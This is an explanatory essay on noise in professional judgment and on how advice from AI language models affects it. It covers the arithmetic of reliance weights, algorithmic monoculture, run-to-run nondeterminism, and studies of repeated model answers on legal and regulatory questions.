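# How AI assistance changes the consistency of professional decisions: model versions, prompt wording and uneven reliance

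## Noise in professional judgment and how AI enters a decision

Professionals often reach different conclusions about the same case. For example, two judges may pass different sentences on the same facts, or two radiologists may disagree about the same scan. Psychologists call the unwanted part of this variation noise, and they distinguish it from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Many professionals now ask an AI language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, for advice before they decide. Shared advice can make colleagues' decisions more consistent. It can also add variation, because the model may answer differently when someone repeats the question, rewords it or asks after the provider has changed the model, and because people differ in how far they follow the advice.

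Take an invented case. Ana and Ben, two claims assessors at one insurer, receive the same file on a kitchen fire. Both consult the AI assistant that their employer provides. Ana settles the claim at $36,000 and Ben at $44,000. They could have parted ways at any of these points:

1. Their own reading of the file. Ben may be more generous in general, or only about fires, or Ana may have had a bad morning.
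2. The facts they gave the assistant. Ana pasted in the whole file, while Ben typed a summary and left out the age of the kitchen.
3. The wording of the question. "What is a fair settlement?" and "Is $45,000 too high?" concern the same facts, but a model may answer them differently (prompt sensitivity).
4. Whatever else the assistant had to work from, such as earlier messages in the conversation or standing instructions that one of them had saved.
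5. The version of the model. If Ana asked on Monday and Ben on Thursday, the provider may have changed it in between (version drift).
6. Chance. An identical prompt, sent to the same model under the same settings, can still bring back different answers (run-to-run variation).
7. Their reading of the reply. A paragraph that gives a range and several caveats leaves room for two honest summaries.
8. How far they moved from their own figure towards the assistant's, which researchers express as a reliance weight from 0 (ignores the advice) to 1 (adopts it). A person who accepts automated advice without enough scrutiny, wrong advice included, shows automation bias.

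Only the first of these existed before the assistant was introduced. An employer who sees only the two settlements cannot tell which of the eight affected them.

### Bias, noise and their arithmetic

A bathroom scale that always reads four pounds light is biased, and one that gives two readings when the same person steps on it twice is noisy. The comparison comes from Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, a Harvard Business Review article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three co-authors. The two kinds of error combine in a simple way. Write the error of each judgment as the average error *b*, which is the bias, plus a deviation *d* from that average. The square of the error is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². The deviations average out to zero, so the middle term vanishes over many judgments, which leaves

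mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the errors. An assistant that brings everyone to the same wrong figure therefore removes the second term and may raise the first. The identity does depend on counting errors by their squares. Where only a near hit counts, a scattered set of judgments that is off target will now and then land on it, as Kahneman and colleagues concede, though they add that no organisation would want to rely on that.

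Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divided noise further in their 2021 book, also called *Noise*. Level noise is the difference between people in average severity. Pattern noise is the difference in how they respond to particular cases: Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, imagines one judge who is reluctant to grant disability benefits for depression but not for chronic pain, and another with the opposite habit. Occasion noise is variation within one person from one time to another, with mood, fatigue or the weather. Suppose that Ana and Ben, before they had the assistant, each assessed two claims twice, some weeks apart (in thousands of dollars):

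| | Burst pipe, first time | Burst pipe, second time | Kitchen fire, first time | Kitchen fire, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 21 | 23 | 33 | 35 |
| Ben | 17 | 19 | 45 | 47 |

Ana averages 28 over all her judgments and Ben 32, so each is 2 away from their joint average of 30, and level noise contributes 2² = 4. If that were the only difference between them, Ana would be 2 below the joint average for each claim. Instead, she is 2 above it on the pipe and 6 below it on the fire. Both figures are 4 away from the expected 2 below, and Ben's differences are the same size in the opposite direction, so pattern noise contributes 4² = 16. Each person's two answers to the same claim are 1 above and 1 below their own average for it, so occasion noise contributes 1² = 1. These three parts, called variance components, add up to 21. If the correct settlements were 17 and 37, the average judgment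 on each claim would be 3 too high, and the mean squared error would be 3² + 21 = 30.

A manager who compared only the two averages would see a gap of $4,000 and miss the $12,000 gap on the fire. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a critical review in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports the book's claim that pattern noise is usually larger than level noise in real organisations too. The book counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise. Separating occasion noise from the rest of pattern noise is more useful once a machine is involved, because a colleague's settled habits and a passing mood need different remedies.

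### How much professionals vary without AI

Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer by having several professionals judge the same cases independently and comparing the results. Kahneman and colleagues call this a noise audit. They ran two at financial firms whose employees put dollar values on files, with about 70 participants at one firm and about 50 at the other. For each pair of employees, they divided the gap between the two values by their average, so $600 and $1,000 differ by 50%. Executives had expected gaps of 5% to 10%, but the averages were 48% and 60%. Long experience made little difference, with averages of 46% and 62% among employees who had five or more years in the job.

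The same article gives two often-repeated figures for how much professionals disagree with themselves. The first is that software developers' estimates of the same task on two different days differed by 71% on average. This figure comes from *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, for which Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced consultants, a small sample, to estimate programming tasks in three sessions about a month apart. Six of the tasks came up twice, unannounced, which gave 42 pairs of estimates. The researchers divided the higher estimate in each pair by the lower and subtracted one, so estimates of 10 and 15 hours differ by 50%. (By the measure in the noise audits, they would differ by 40%.) One consultant estimated 80 hours for a task and later 30, while another estimated 40 hours for it both times. Large changes like the first raised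 the mean considerably, so the median of 50% is probably the better baseline. The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7.

The other figure is a correlation of 0.61 between two assessments of the same biopsies by the same pathologists. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, trace it to a 1974 paper by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn. At that correlation, the first assessment accounts for about 37% of the variation in the second (0.61 squared).

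Breast screening in England supplies a far larger baseline for differences between people. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed the mammograms of 401,682 women, each of which two readers had judged independently. Among the 86,287 women at their first screening, the readers agreed in 93.6% of cases on whether to recall the woman for further tests. That sounds high, but each reader recalled fewer than one woman in ten, and two people who mostly say no will agree most of the time whatever the images show. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

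kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first reader recalled 9.6% of the women and the second 8.9%. If they had recalled women at random at those rates, both would have recalled 0.8% of the women and both would have passed 82.4%, so they would have agreed by chance on about 83.3%. Kappa is then (93.6 − 83.3) / (100 − 83.3), or 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa is unreliable when one outcome is rare, which is Quinn and colleagues' main objection to it, but a plain count also shows limited agreement on recalls. At least one reader wanted to recall 10,721 of these women, and both wanted to recall only 5,179, fewer than half. Farmer, Gonin and Hanna reported in *Discordance in the Histopathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma and Melanocytic Nevi* that eight expert pathologists who examined 37 skin specimens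 for melanomas and moles reached a kappa of 0.50.

Professional decisions thus already contain a good deal of noise before an AI tool is introduced, so it is more useful to compare the consistency of AI-assisted decisions with these figures than with perfect consistency.

### What a language model does with a question

A language model continues the text it is given, which is called the prompt. The prompt includes the user's question and any pasted documents, earlier messages and hidden instructions from the employer or provider. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Picking at random according to those probabilities is called sampling.

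A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a model gives "approve" 60% and "refuse" 40% at a temperature of 1, the figures become 69% and 31% at 0.5, and "approve" is all but certain close to 0. Each token also affects the ones after it, so one early pick can determine the whole answer, including its supporting reasons. A reader who sees a single reply cannot tell if the opposite one was nearly as likely.

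Providers also change their models. A snapshot is a dated version of a model, and an alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version. If an office's software calls an alias, the provider may switch it to a different model under the same name, which is a silent change. In a replacement, the provider openly substitutes a successor.

The simplest measure of this inconsistency is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes when only the run, the wording or the version changes. If an insurer runs 200 claims through a model twice and 14 of them move from "pay" to "investigate" or back, the flip rate is 7%. The two mammogram readers at first screenings differed on 6.4% of women, but that figure comes from changing the person.

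### Why a formula removes noise and a language model may not

Long before chatbots, researchers on judgment recommended algorithms as a remedy for noise. They meant something like a fixed risk score, which multiplies each of a few inputs (income, debts, missed payments) by a set weight and adds up the results. The same inputs always produce the same score, which Kahneman and colleagues regard as the key advantage of such formulas over people. They write that in several hundred comparisons over 60 years, algorithms were more accurate than professionals about half the time and roughly tied with them in the rest. The 2021 book extended the argument from simple rules to AI. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) states without qualification that algorithms eliminate noise, and in a 2023 interview with *The Regulatory Review*, Sunstein said that they "cannot be noisy".

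This is true of a formula if everyone gives it the same numbers, but they may not. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite a 1990 experiment in which 14 project leaders estimated the effort that one software project would take. Their unaided estimates had a mean of 28 person-months and a standard deviation of 18. When they used a formal model, the standard deviation was still 14, probably because such models need a good deal of expert judgment as input. So even a perfectly consistent tool can leave most of the disagreement in place when people choose its inputs.

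*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* objects that the book treats machine learning like traditional programming. Programmers write the rules of a traditional program, but a machine-learning system derives its own from examples, which the review argues can amplify some types of noise. This is a little too strong as a general claim about machine learning, because a trained model that is never retrained and always reports its top-scoring answer is as repeatable as any formula, however obscure its rules. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, a direct reply to Sunstein, is milder and largely accepts the theoretical position, with empirical and technical cautions.

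The guarantee does not hold for a conversational language model. Because the model samples its output, the same input can produce different outputs. Users write their input as free text, so two users with the same facts will almost never enter the same input. The provider can also replace the model. In the framework's terms, run-to-run variation is the machine's counterpart of occasion noise, and two versions of a model can differ in level and pattern much as two judges do.

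Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises research in which language models often matched human accuracy without reproducing human noise, yet reacted more sharply than people often do to small changes in a situation. That would be a different kind of inconsistency from the human kind, not necessarily a larger one, and its size needs to be measured for each task. The question is now a practical one in law, where some scholars, lawyers and judges have proposed that courts ask models such as ChatGPT and Claude what a disputed term in a contract or statute means. A few would let the models decide whole cases. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that the models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

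### When variation is worth keeping

Variation counts as noise only if it is unwanted, and the definition does not specify who decides this. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* asks why, when a lenient judge and an average judge differ, the lenient one should be considered noisy. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that differences between people can reflect knowledge, moral views and experience that others lack. A method that reduces inconsistency may therefore push everyone towards the majority's view and suppress minority views that were held for a reason.

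It matters a good deal whether anyone notices the disagreement. Kahneman and colleagues describe a customer who mistakenly sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm, received very different quotes and took the business to a competitor. Ordinarily only one office would have handled the application, and neither the customer nor the firm would have known that the quote depended on which office it was. Such variation leaves the outcome to chance, and it is hard to find anyone who benefits from it.

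English breast screening uses disagreement between readers to identify cases that need another look. Its guidelines recommend pairing readers who recall many women with readers who recall few, and cases on which the two disagree go to arbitration. At first screenings, 7.5% of women were recalled after this process, fewer than either reader had recommended. If both readers relied on the same AI tool, they would probably agree more often, and some cases that only one of them would have caught unaided would not reach arbitration.

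## The arithmetic of combining a person's judgment with AI advice

Two professionals who rely on the same AI tool will usually agree more than they did before. How much more depends on where the tool's answer lies and how unevenly they follow it. For decisions that are numbers, such as a settlement or a risk score, a short formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose a person would have chosen *h* unaided, the AI answers *a*, and the person settles on

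*d* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wa*

where *w* is the reliance weight. Someone whose own figure is 40, and who gives the AI's 60 a weight of 0.25, ends at 45.

Psychologists used this measure for advice between people well before chatbots. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, calculate the weight as (final − initial) / (advice − initial), which is the same equation rearranged. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) fits the equation to forecasts that people revised after seeing advice, and estimates average weights of 0.65 for an enterprise AI and 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert. People also differ in *w*, and those differences can matter more for consistency than the average does.

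### The variance across people

When many people judge the same case, their own figures have mean μₕ and variance σₕ², the AI's answers to them have mean μₐ and variance σₐ², and their reliance weights have mean *m* and variance *v*. We assume that these three quantities are independent of one another, so people with unusually high figures, for example, trust the AI as much on average as everyone else does.

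Start with only those people who share one particular weight *w*. Their average decision is μₕ + *w*(μₐ − μₕ), and the variance of their decisions is (1 − *w*)²σₕ² + *w*²σₐ². By the law of total variance, the variance across everybody is the average of these within-group variances plus the variance of the group averages. The average of *w*² is *m*² + *v*, and the average of (1 − *w*)² is (1 − *m*)² + *v*. The group averages differ only because *w* multiplies the gap μₐ − μₕ, so their variance is *v*(μₐ − μₕ)². Altogether:

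variance of *d* = [(1 − *m*)² + *v*]σₕ² + [*m*² + *v*]σₐ² + *v*(μₐ − μₕ)²

The σₕ² term is what remains of people's own disagreement. It shrinks as they rely more on the AI and reaches zero only if everyone adopts the AI's answer unchanged.

The σₐ² term is the disagreement the AI adds when it gives different people different answers, because of run-to-run variation, prompt sensitivity or version drift. It grows with reliance and is zero if everyone sees the same answer.

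The remaining term, *v*(μₐ − μₕ)², comes from uneven reliance. When the AI's answer is far from what the group would have said, the people who follow it end up far from the people who do not. Doubling the distance between the AI's answer and the group's quadruples this term.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a large team of assessors scores the same file for severity. Unaided, their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the variance is 100. They all then see the same AI score and move their own scores toward it. The average assessor moves half way (*m* = 0.5), and the fraction moved has a standard deviation of 0.3 between people (*v* = 0.09).

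Their own disagreement then contributes (0.25 + 0.09) × 100 = 34. If the AI's advice is 10 points from the team's unaided average, uneven reliance adds 0.09 × 10² = 9, and the total of 43 is less than half the 100 without advice. If the advice is 30 points away, uneven reliance adds 81, and the total of 115 is higher than without advice. The break-even gap is about 27 points, found by solving 34 + 0.09 × gap² = 100.

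If each assessor received a separate AI answer, and those answers had a standard deviation of 10, the variance would increase by another 34. If everyone relied equally on a shared answer (*v* = 0), the variance would fall to 25 regardless of the gap.

| Variance of the team's scores (100 unaided) | AI 10 points from the team's average | AI 30 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers, uneven reliance | 77 | 149 |
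| Shared answer, uneven reliance | 43 | 115 |
| Separate answers, equal reliance | 50 | 50 |
| Shared answer, equal reliance | 25 | 25 |

The better remedy therefore depends on the gap between the AI and the team. When the AI is close to the team, giving everyone the same answer helps slightly more (77 to 43) than getting everyone to rely on the AI equally (77 to 50). When the AI is 30 points away, equal reliance helps much more (149 to 50) than a shared answer (149 to 115).

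The calculations so far measure only consistency, but accuracy also depends on bias. Suppose the team's unaided average is exactly right. An AI that is *g* points off then gives the team a bias of 0.5*g*, and the mean squared error is 34 + 0.09*g*² + 0.25*g*². This error exceeds the unaided 100 once the gap is more than about 14 points. Between 14 and 27 points, the advice makes the team more consistent but less accurate. If instead the AI is right and the team's unaided average is 30 points off, the advice raises the variance from 100 to 115 but cuts the mean squared error from 1,000 to 340. In both cases, a manager who tracked only disagreement would be wrong about whether the advice improved accuracy.

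Uneven reliance can also look like a difference in temperament. If the AI scores fires 30 points above the team and burst pipes 30 points below it, the people who rely on it most will seem harsh on fires and lenient on pipes, but their average across both kinds of claim will look like everyone else's. This is pattern noise caused by differences in how much people trust the tool.

### An error that everyone shares

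If the provider replaces the model with a version that scores such files 20 points higher, the team's average rises by *m* × 20, or 10 points, whatever the team's size. The spread of scores may stay the same. For example, if the old answer was 10 points below the team's unaided average and the new one is 10 points above it, the variance is 43 both before and after the replacement, so a noise audit would not detect the change.

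Individual errors behave differently, because high and low ones cancel in an average. Suppose the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 10. If 100 people each get a separate answer, the AI's errors add 34/100, or 0.34, to the variance of the group's average decision. If all 100 get the same answer, the shared error adds about 25.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) nearly tested this shift in the average directly in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*. They asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed each one a portfolio from one of two AI models. GPT-4 Turbo had produced a risky portfolio and GPT-4o a cautious one from the same product information, and participants did not know which model had advised them. About 37% of the difference between the two portfolios appeared in people's final choices, which corresponds to an *m* of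 0.37. The experiment used one fixed portfolio from each model, so it shows how changing the advice affects people's choices, but not how the two models differ in general.

The evidence suggests that different AI tools tend to make the same errors, which reduces the benefit of using several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

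Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same data and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But their method can also attribute too much agreement to question difficulty. When they applied it to OpenAI's models alone, they found hardly any correlation beyond what hard questions would explain, though the models probably share much of their design and training. Why models fail together matters less to an office that buys a second tool to catch the first one's mistakes, since a mistake that both make goes uncaught whatever its cause.

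A forecasting study provides a figure that fits the formula more directly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging three equally accurate models with that correlation removes only about 15% of the error variance, compared with two-thirds if their errors were independent. Part of the correlation arises because Spiro measured error as the estimate minus an outcome of 0 or 1. By that measure, the errors of two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50% would have a correlation of 1. For this reason, and because the models date from 2024, the exact figure deserves little weight.

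### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region that plants a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a rare shock of this kind, when the farming comparison would lead one to expect everyone to gain from using the most accurate tool.

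In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it ranks the candidates independently and may find an excellent one whom the algorithm ranked too low.

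The proof starts from the level of algorithm accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with the algorithm or an evaluator. This level exists because the firm would do better with an evaluator if the algorithm were only as accurate as the evaluators, and better with the algorithm if it were nearly perfect. At this level, two firms that both use the algorithm get the same total value as a firm with an evaluator would get from two rounds, hiring first in one and second, after an algorithm user, in the other. Two firms with evaluators get more, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this level, each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, but their two hires together are worse than if neither had adopted it. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road can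 lengthen everyone's journey. It requires two conditions on how the rankings err, which common statistical models of ranking satisfy, and it applies to algorithms that are somewhat better than people, since a nearly perfect one would raise the total.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (this is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 author is Jon), proved that when each firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable, for any number of firms and sources. They find this reassuring, though it still allows a loss of up to half the value. That figure is a worst case, not an estimate. The guarantee requires every source to be more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order, and a tool with a strong systematic bias might not meet this requirement. The guarantee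 weakens as sources depart further from the requirement, and there is no guarantee if the departure has no limit.

Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the general worry. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) respond to the common objection that one shared algorithm would shut the same people out of every job. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people left without one is fixed too, and a candidate whom one firm passes over moves up the next firm's list. This is convincing for hiring but weaker for much professional advice, because there is no fixed number of insurance payouts or cancer diagnoses. They concede that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, a person would have better chances with many different algorithms than with one. The same reasoning applies to a patient who seeks a second opinion.

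They also point out that human errors are correlated even without a shared algorithm, since hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. A single tool can also pool many judgments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' separate estimates chose the best people, separate rankings did almost as well, and an ordinary shared ranking did worst. They doubt that firms would pay to build the pooled version, since it requires all the information that the firms would have collected separately.

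The objection they find most compelling is that sharing information can hinder learning. If everyone consults the same record and picks whatever has done best so far, one unlucky start can make them all abandon the better option for good. Separate groups with separate records are less likely to make the same mistake, and in the simulations the better option was easier to identify afterwards when the groups did not share information. Similarly, a profession that takes all its advice from one model could stop trying the alternatives that would show where the model is wrong.

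### A simulation in which noisy advice does less harm

In the formula, variation in the advice only adds to the variation in decisions. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, argue that it can also do some good. They built an agent-based model, a program in which simulated individuals follow simple rules while researchers observe the overall result. Four decision-makers, rather like police officers on patrol, wander at random among 1,000 subjects, 900 of whom are "bad". At each encounter the officer starts with a belief *z*, between 0 and 1, that the subject is bad. Advice changes the belief to

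*z*\* = *z*^β + ε

and the officer detains the subject if the result is at least 0.5. Advice with β = 1 is neutral, a smaller β pushes towards detention and a larger one away from it. The random shock ε lies between −*c* and *c*. An algorithm has *c* = 0, and a human adviser has *c* = 0.25 or 0.5. The researchers ran each of 27 combinations of bias and noise 50 times.

Biased advice changed the number of detentions a good deal, but noise reduced the effect. Both results follow from the rule. If starting beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, neutral advice leads to detention for 50% of subjects. With β = 0.25, a strong push towards detention, and no noise, an officer detains anyone with a starting belief of at least 0.0625, which is 94% of subjects. If shocks are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the chance of detention for each subject is *z*^0.25, which averages 80%.

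Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied interpret this as officers falling back on their prior beliefs. Their other results do not fit that well, because noise also made groups of hesitant or aggressive officers behave more like undecided ones, and so less in line with those beliefs. A simpler explanation is that large shocks turn the decision partly into a coin toss, which pulls any lopsided rate towards 50%. Lowering *w* weakens biased advice without adding randomness.

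They also found that noisier advice did not make the total number of detentions vary more from run to run. Chance meetings between officers and subjects caused most of that variation, and they conclude that noise audits may be unable to trace an organisation's noise to its sources. But this finding concerns totals, while a noise audit compares judgments of the same case. Under neutral advice, an officer whose starting belief about a subject is 0.3 never detains that subject if there is no noise, but detains them 30% of the time if *c* = 0.5. These chance differences cancel out over hundreds of encounters, but they still affect whether a particular person is detained.

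The simulation's largest limit is that the officers' beliefs are random draws, unrelated to whether the subject is bad. Nobody in the simulation has any skill, so it cannot show how much harm noise does when the adviser is good. The simulation also assumes that algorithms are free of noise, which the paper acknowledges is debated, but a language model can be both biased and noisy.

### Where the formula fails

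Many professional decisions are yes or no, and for these a smaller spread of scores does not guarantee more agreement. Suppose the invented team's scores follow a bell curve, and assessors refer a file for investigation if they score it at least 5 points above the team's unaided average. Without AI, 31% would refer it, and two assessors picked at random would disagree 43% of the time. If everyone moves exactly halfway to a shared AI answer 10 points above the unaided average, the variance falls from 100 to 25. But the team's average is now at the threshold, so half refer the file and two assessors disagree 50% of the time. Version changes can also have much larger effects near a threshold. If a new version moves the AI's answer from the team's unaided average to 20 points above it, the share who refer the file rises from 16% to 84%.

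The formula also assumes that people form their own estimate before they see the AI's, but in practice they may read the AI's answer first. In the five studies of *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015), people who saw advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up near the advice than when people had made their own estimate first. Anchoring, the pull of the first number people see, might be expected to have the opposite effect. Whether people move toward the advice or away from it, *h* is no longer independent of *a*, and nobody can calculate *w* because they never made an unaided judgment.

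The AI's answer can also depend on the person's own judgment. An assessor who asks "Is $45,000 too high?" has told the AI what they think, and its answer may lean towards that figure. This dependence adds 2(*m* − *m*² − *v*) times the covariance of *h* and *a* to the variance. In the example with separate answers and a gap of 10 points, a correlation of 0.5 between each person's own score and the answer they receive would raise the variance from 77 to 93, leaving the team's scores almost as spread out as they were without the AI.

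Finally, reliance may depend on the size of the disagreement. Schultze and colleagues ran six experiments in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in food and then received advice. In most of the experiments, the advice differed from the person's own estimate by 5% to 150%. The weight people gave the advice rose until it was about 64% away from their estimate and then fell slightly, though the fall was not statistically reliable when the experiments were combined. People mostly ignored advice that was very close to their own view. In the fifth experiment, they ignored the nearest advice about 80% of the time and advice further away about 40% of the time. These experiments were not about AI, but if people treat AI advice the same way, it will reduce large disagreements between colleagues and leave many small ones unchanged.

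In a recent experiment with AI, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it (a correlation of 0.40), even though they rated its advice as less sound. This doesn't show that they gave distant advice more weight, because someone who always moves halfway towards the AI's ranking also moves further when they start further away. To find out whether the weight changes with distance, researchers need to estimate it at each distance instead of relying on a single average. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, for example, reports a pooled weight of 0.65, but its method gives more influence to rounds in which the forecaster and the AI were far apart, so the figure may be a poor guide to what people do when the AI nearly agrees with them.

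## Asking a model the same question repeatedly

Run-to-run variation is the disagreement among the AI's answers (part of the σₐ² term in the formula) that remains when everyone words the question identically.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

Most of the variation between answers comes from sampling, the random choice among possible next tokens. Setting the temperature to 0 removes this randomness, because the software then always picks the most probable token, but the answers still vary because of rounding.

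Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model uses more digits, but it does an enormous number of additions for each token, and their order can still change the total.

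In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article that the AI company Thinking Machines published in 2025, Horace He argues that the order changes between runs because the number of other requests on the server varies. A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch, and the software splits up long sums differently for small batches and large ones, so a user's answer depends slightly on how busy the server is. Horace He rejects the common explanation that chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated on the same chip, gives exactly the same result every time.

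A rounding difference this small changes the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a model that anyone can download and run, 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical every time. Then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but a similar one early in a legal analysis could lead the model to pick a different winner.

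The remedy is batch-invariant serving, software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. But it is slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. The slowdown may be shrinking. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured a slowdown of 18% with another model. Suzuki has an interest in the result, because he or she works for a company that built a deterministic system of this kind.

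An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own hardware can make this choice, but a customer of a commercial service cannot control batching and often cannot control temperature. Suzuki tested seven commercial models, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud platform. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected a temperature of 0, and four accepted the setting but ignored it, according to the provider's documentation.

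### Questions that divided judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 cases in which a panel of US federal appeals judges had split, usually two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed and the two arguments equally strong. They then asked three models which party should prevail, putting each question to each model 20 times at temperature 0. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, was unstable on 28% of a subset of 50 questions.

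These figures are higher than flip rates would be, because a question counts as unstable even if 19 answers favour one party and only one favours the other. Two runs of such a question, picked at random, disagree only 10% of the time. Even if every unstable question had split ten to ten, two runs would have disagreed on about 6% of all questions for Claude, 23% for GPT-4o and 27% for Gemini. The true rates were lower, since many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions had only one or two dissenting answers.

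A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. In one case about commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models gave both answers to that question.

The more stable model was not more accurate. Claude was unstable on a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o, but it agreed with the actual court 53% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 46% for Gemini. The court's ruling is a weak standard here, because the judges themselves disagreed and the summaries presented both sides as equally strong.

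### A thousand runs per task

A larger number of repetitions appears in National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025), in which a researcher reports running each of a set of legal tasks 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The underlying paper is probably Or Cohen-Sasson's *Stochastic Justice: Legal Inconsistency by Human and AI* (2025), which Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, mentions as a recent article on the subject. The ranges below run from the least to the most consistent model:

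| Type of task | Complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (multiple choice, as in a bar exam) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis (applying the law to new facts) | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Research (finding and citing authorities) | under 26% | 21–75% |

Two answers count as consistent only if their outcome and reasoning both agree, though their wording can differ. "No" and "Unenforceable" count as the same answer to a question about a contract clause, but two memos that reach the same conclusion by different reasoning count as inconsistent. The 17% therefore does not mean that the model changed its conclusion in most runs.

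The complex tasks also had more and longer parts. If an answer counts as consistent only when every part matches, and each of five parts matches 90% of the time, the whole answer matches only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Some of the gap between the columns may come from this arithmetic rather than from greater uncertainty about the law. Following the article's advice to split a long query into short ones would raise the score for the same reason, but a lawyer who needs all five parts would gain less than the percentages suggest. At 1,000 runs per task, the headline figure of 12,000 tests covers at most 12 distinct tasks, so the ranges are precise for those tasks but much less informative about legal work in general.

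### Repeat tests on 2026 models

Newer models still vary. In October 2026 Suzuki gave the 14 combinations of model and route 70 prompts, each with public documents about a blood glucose meter and one requirement to check. The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent each prompt five times on each of two days. In 12 of the 14 combinations, the label changed for at least one prompt. The results for the first day, through the developers' own services, were:

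| Model | Prompts (of 70) with a changed label | Prompts with different evidence cited | Chance that two runs differ in label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 11 | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 11 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 23 | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 42 | 9.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 | 10.3% |

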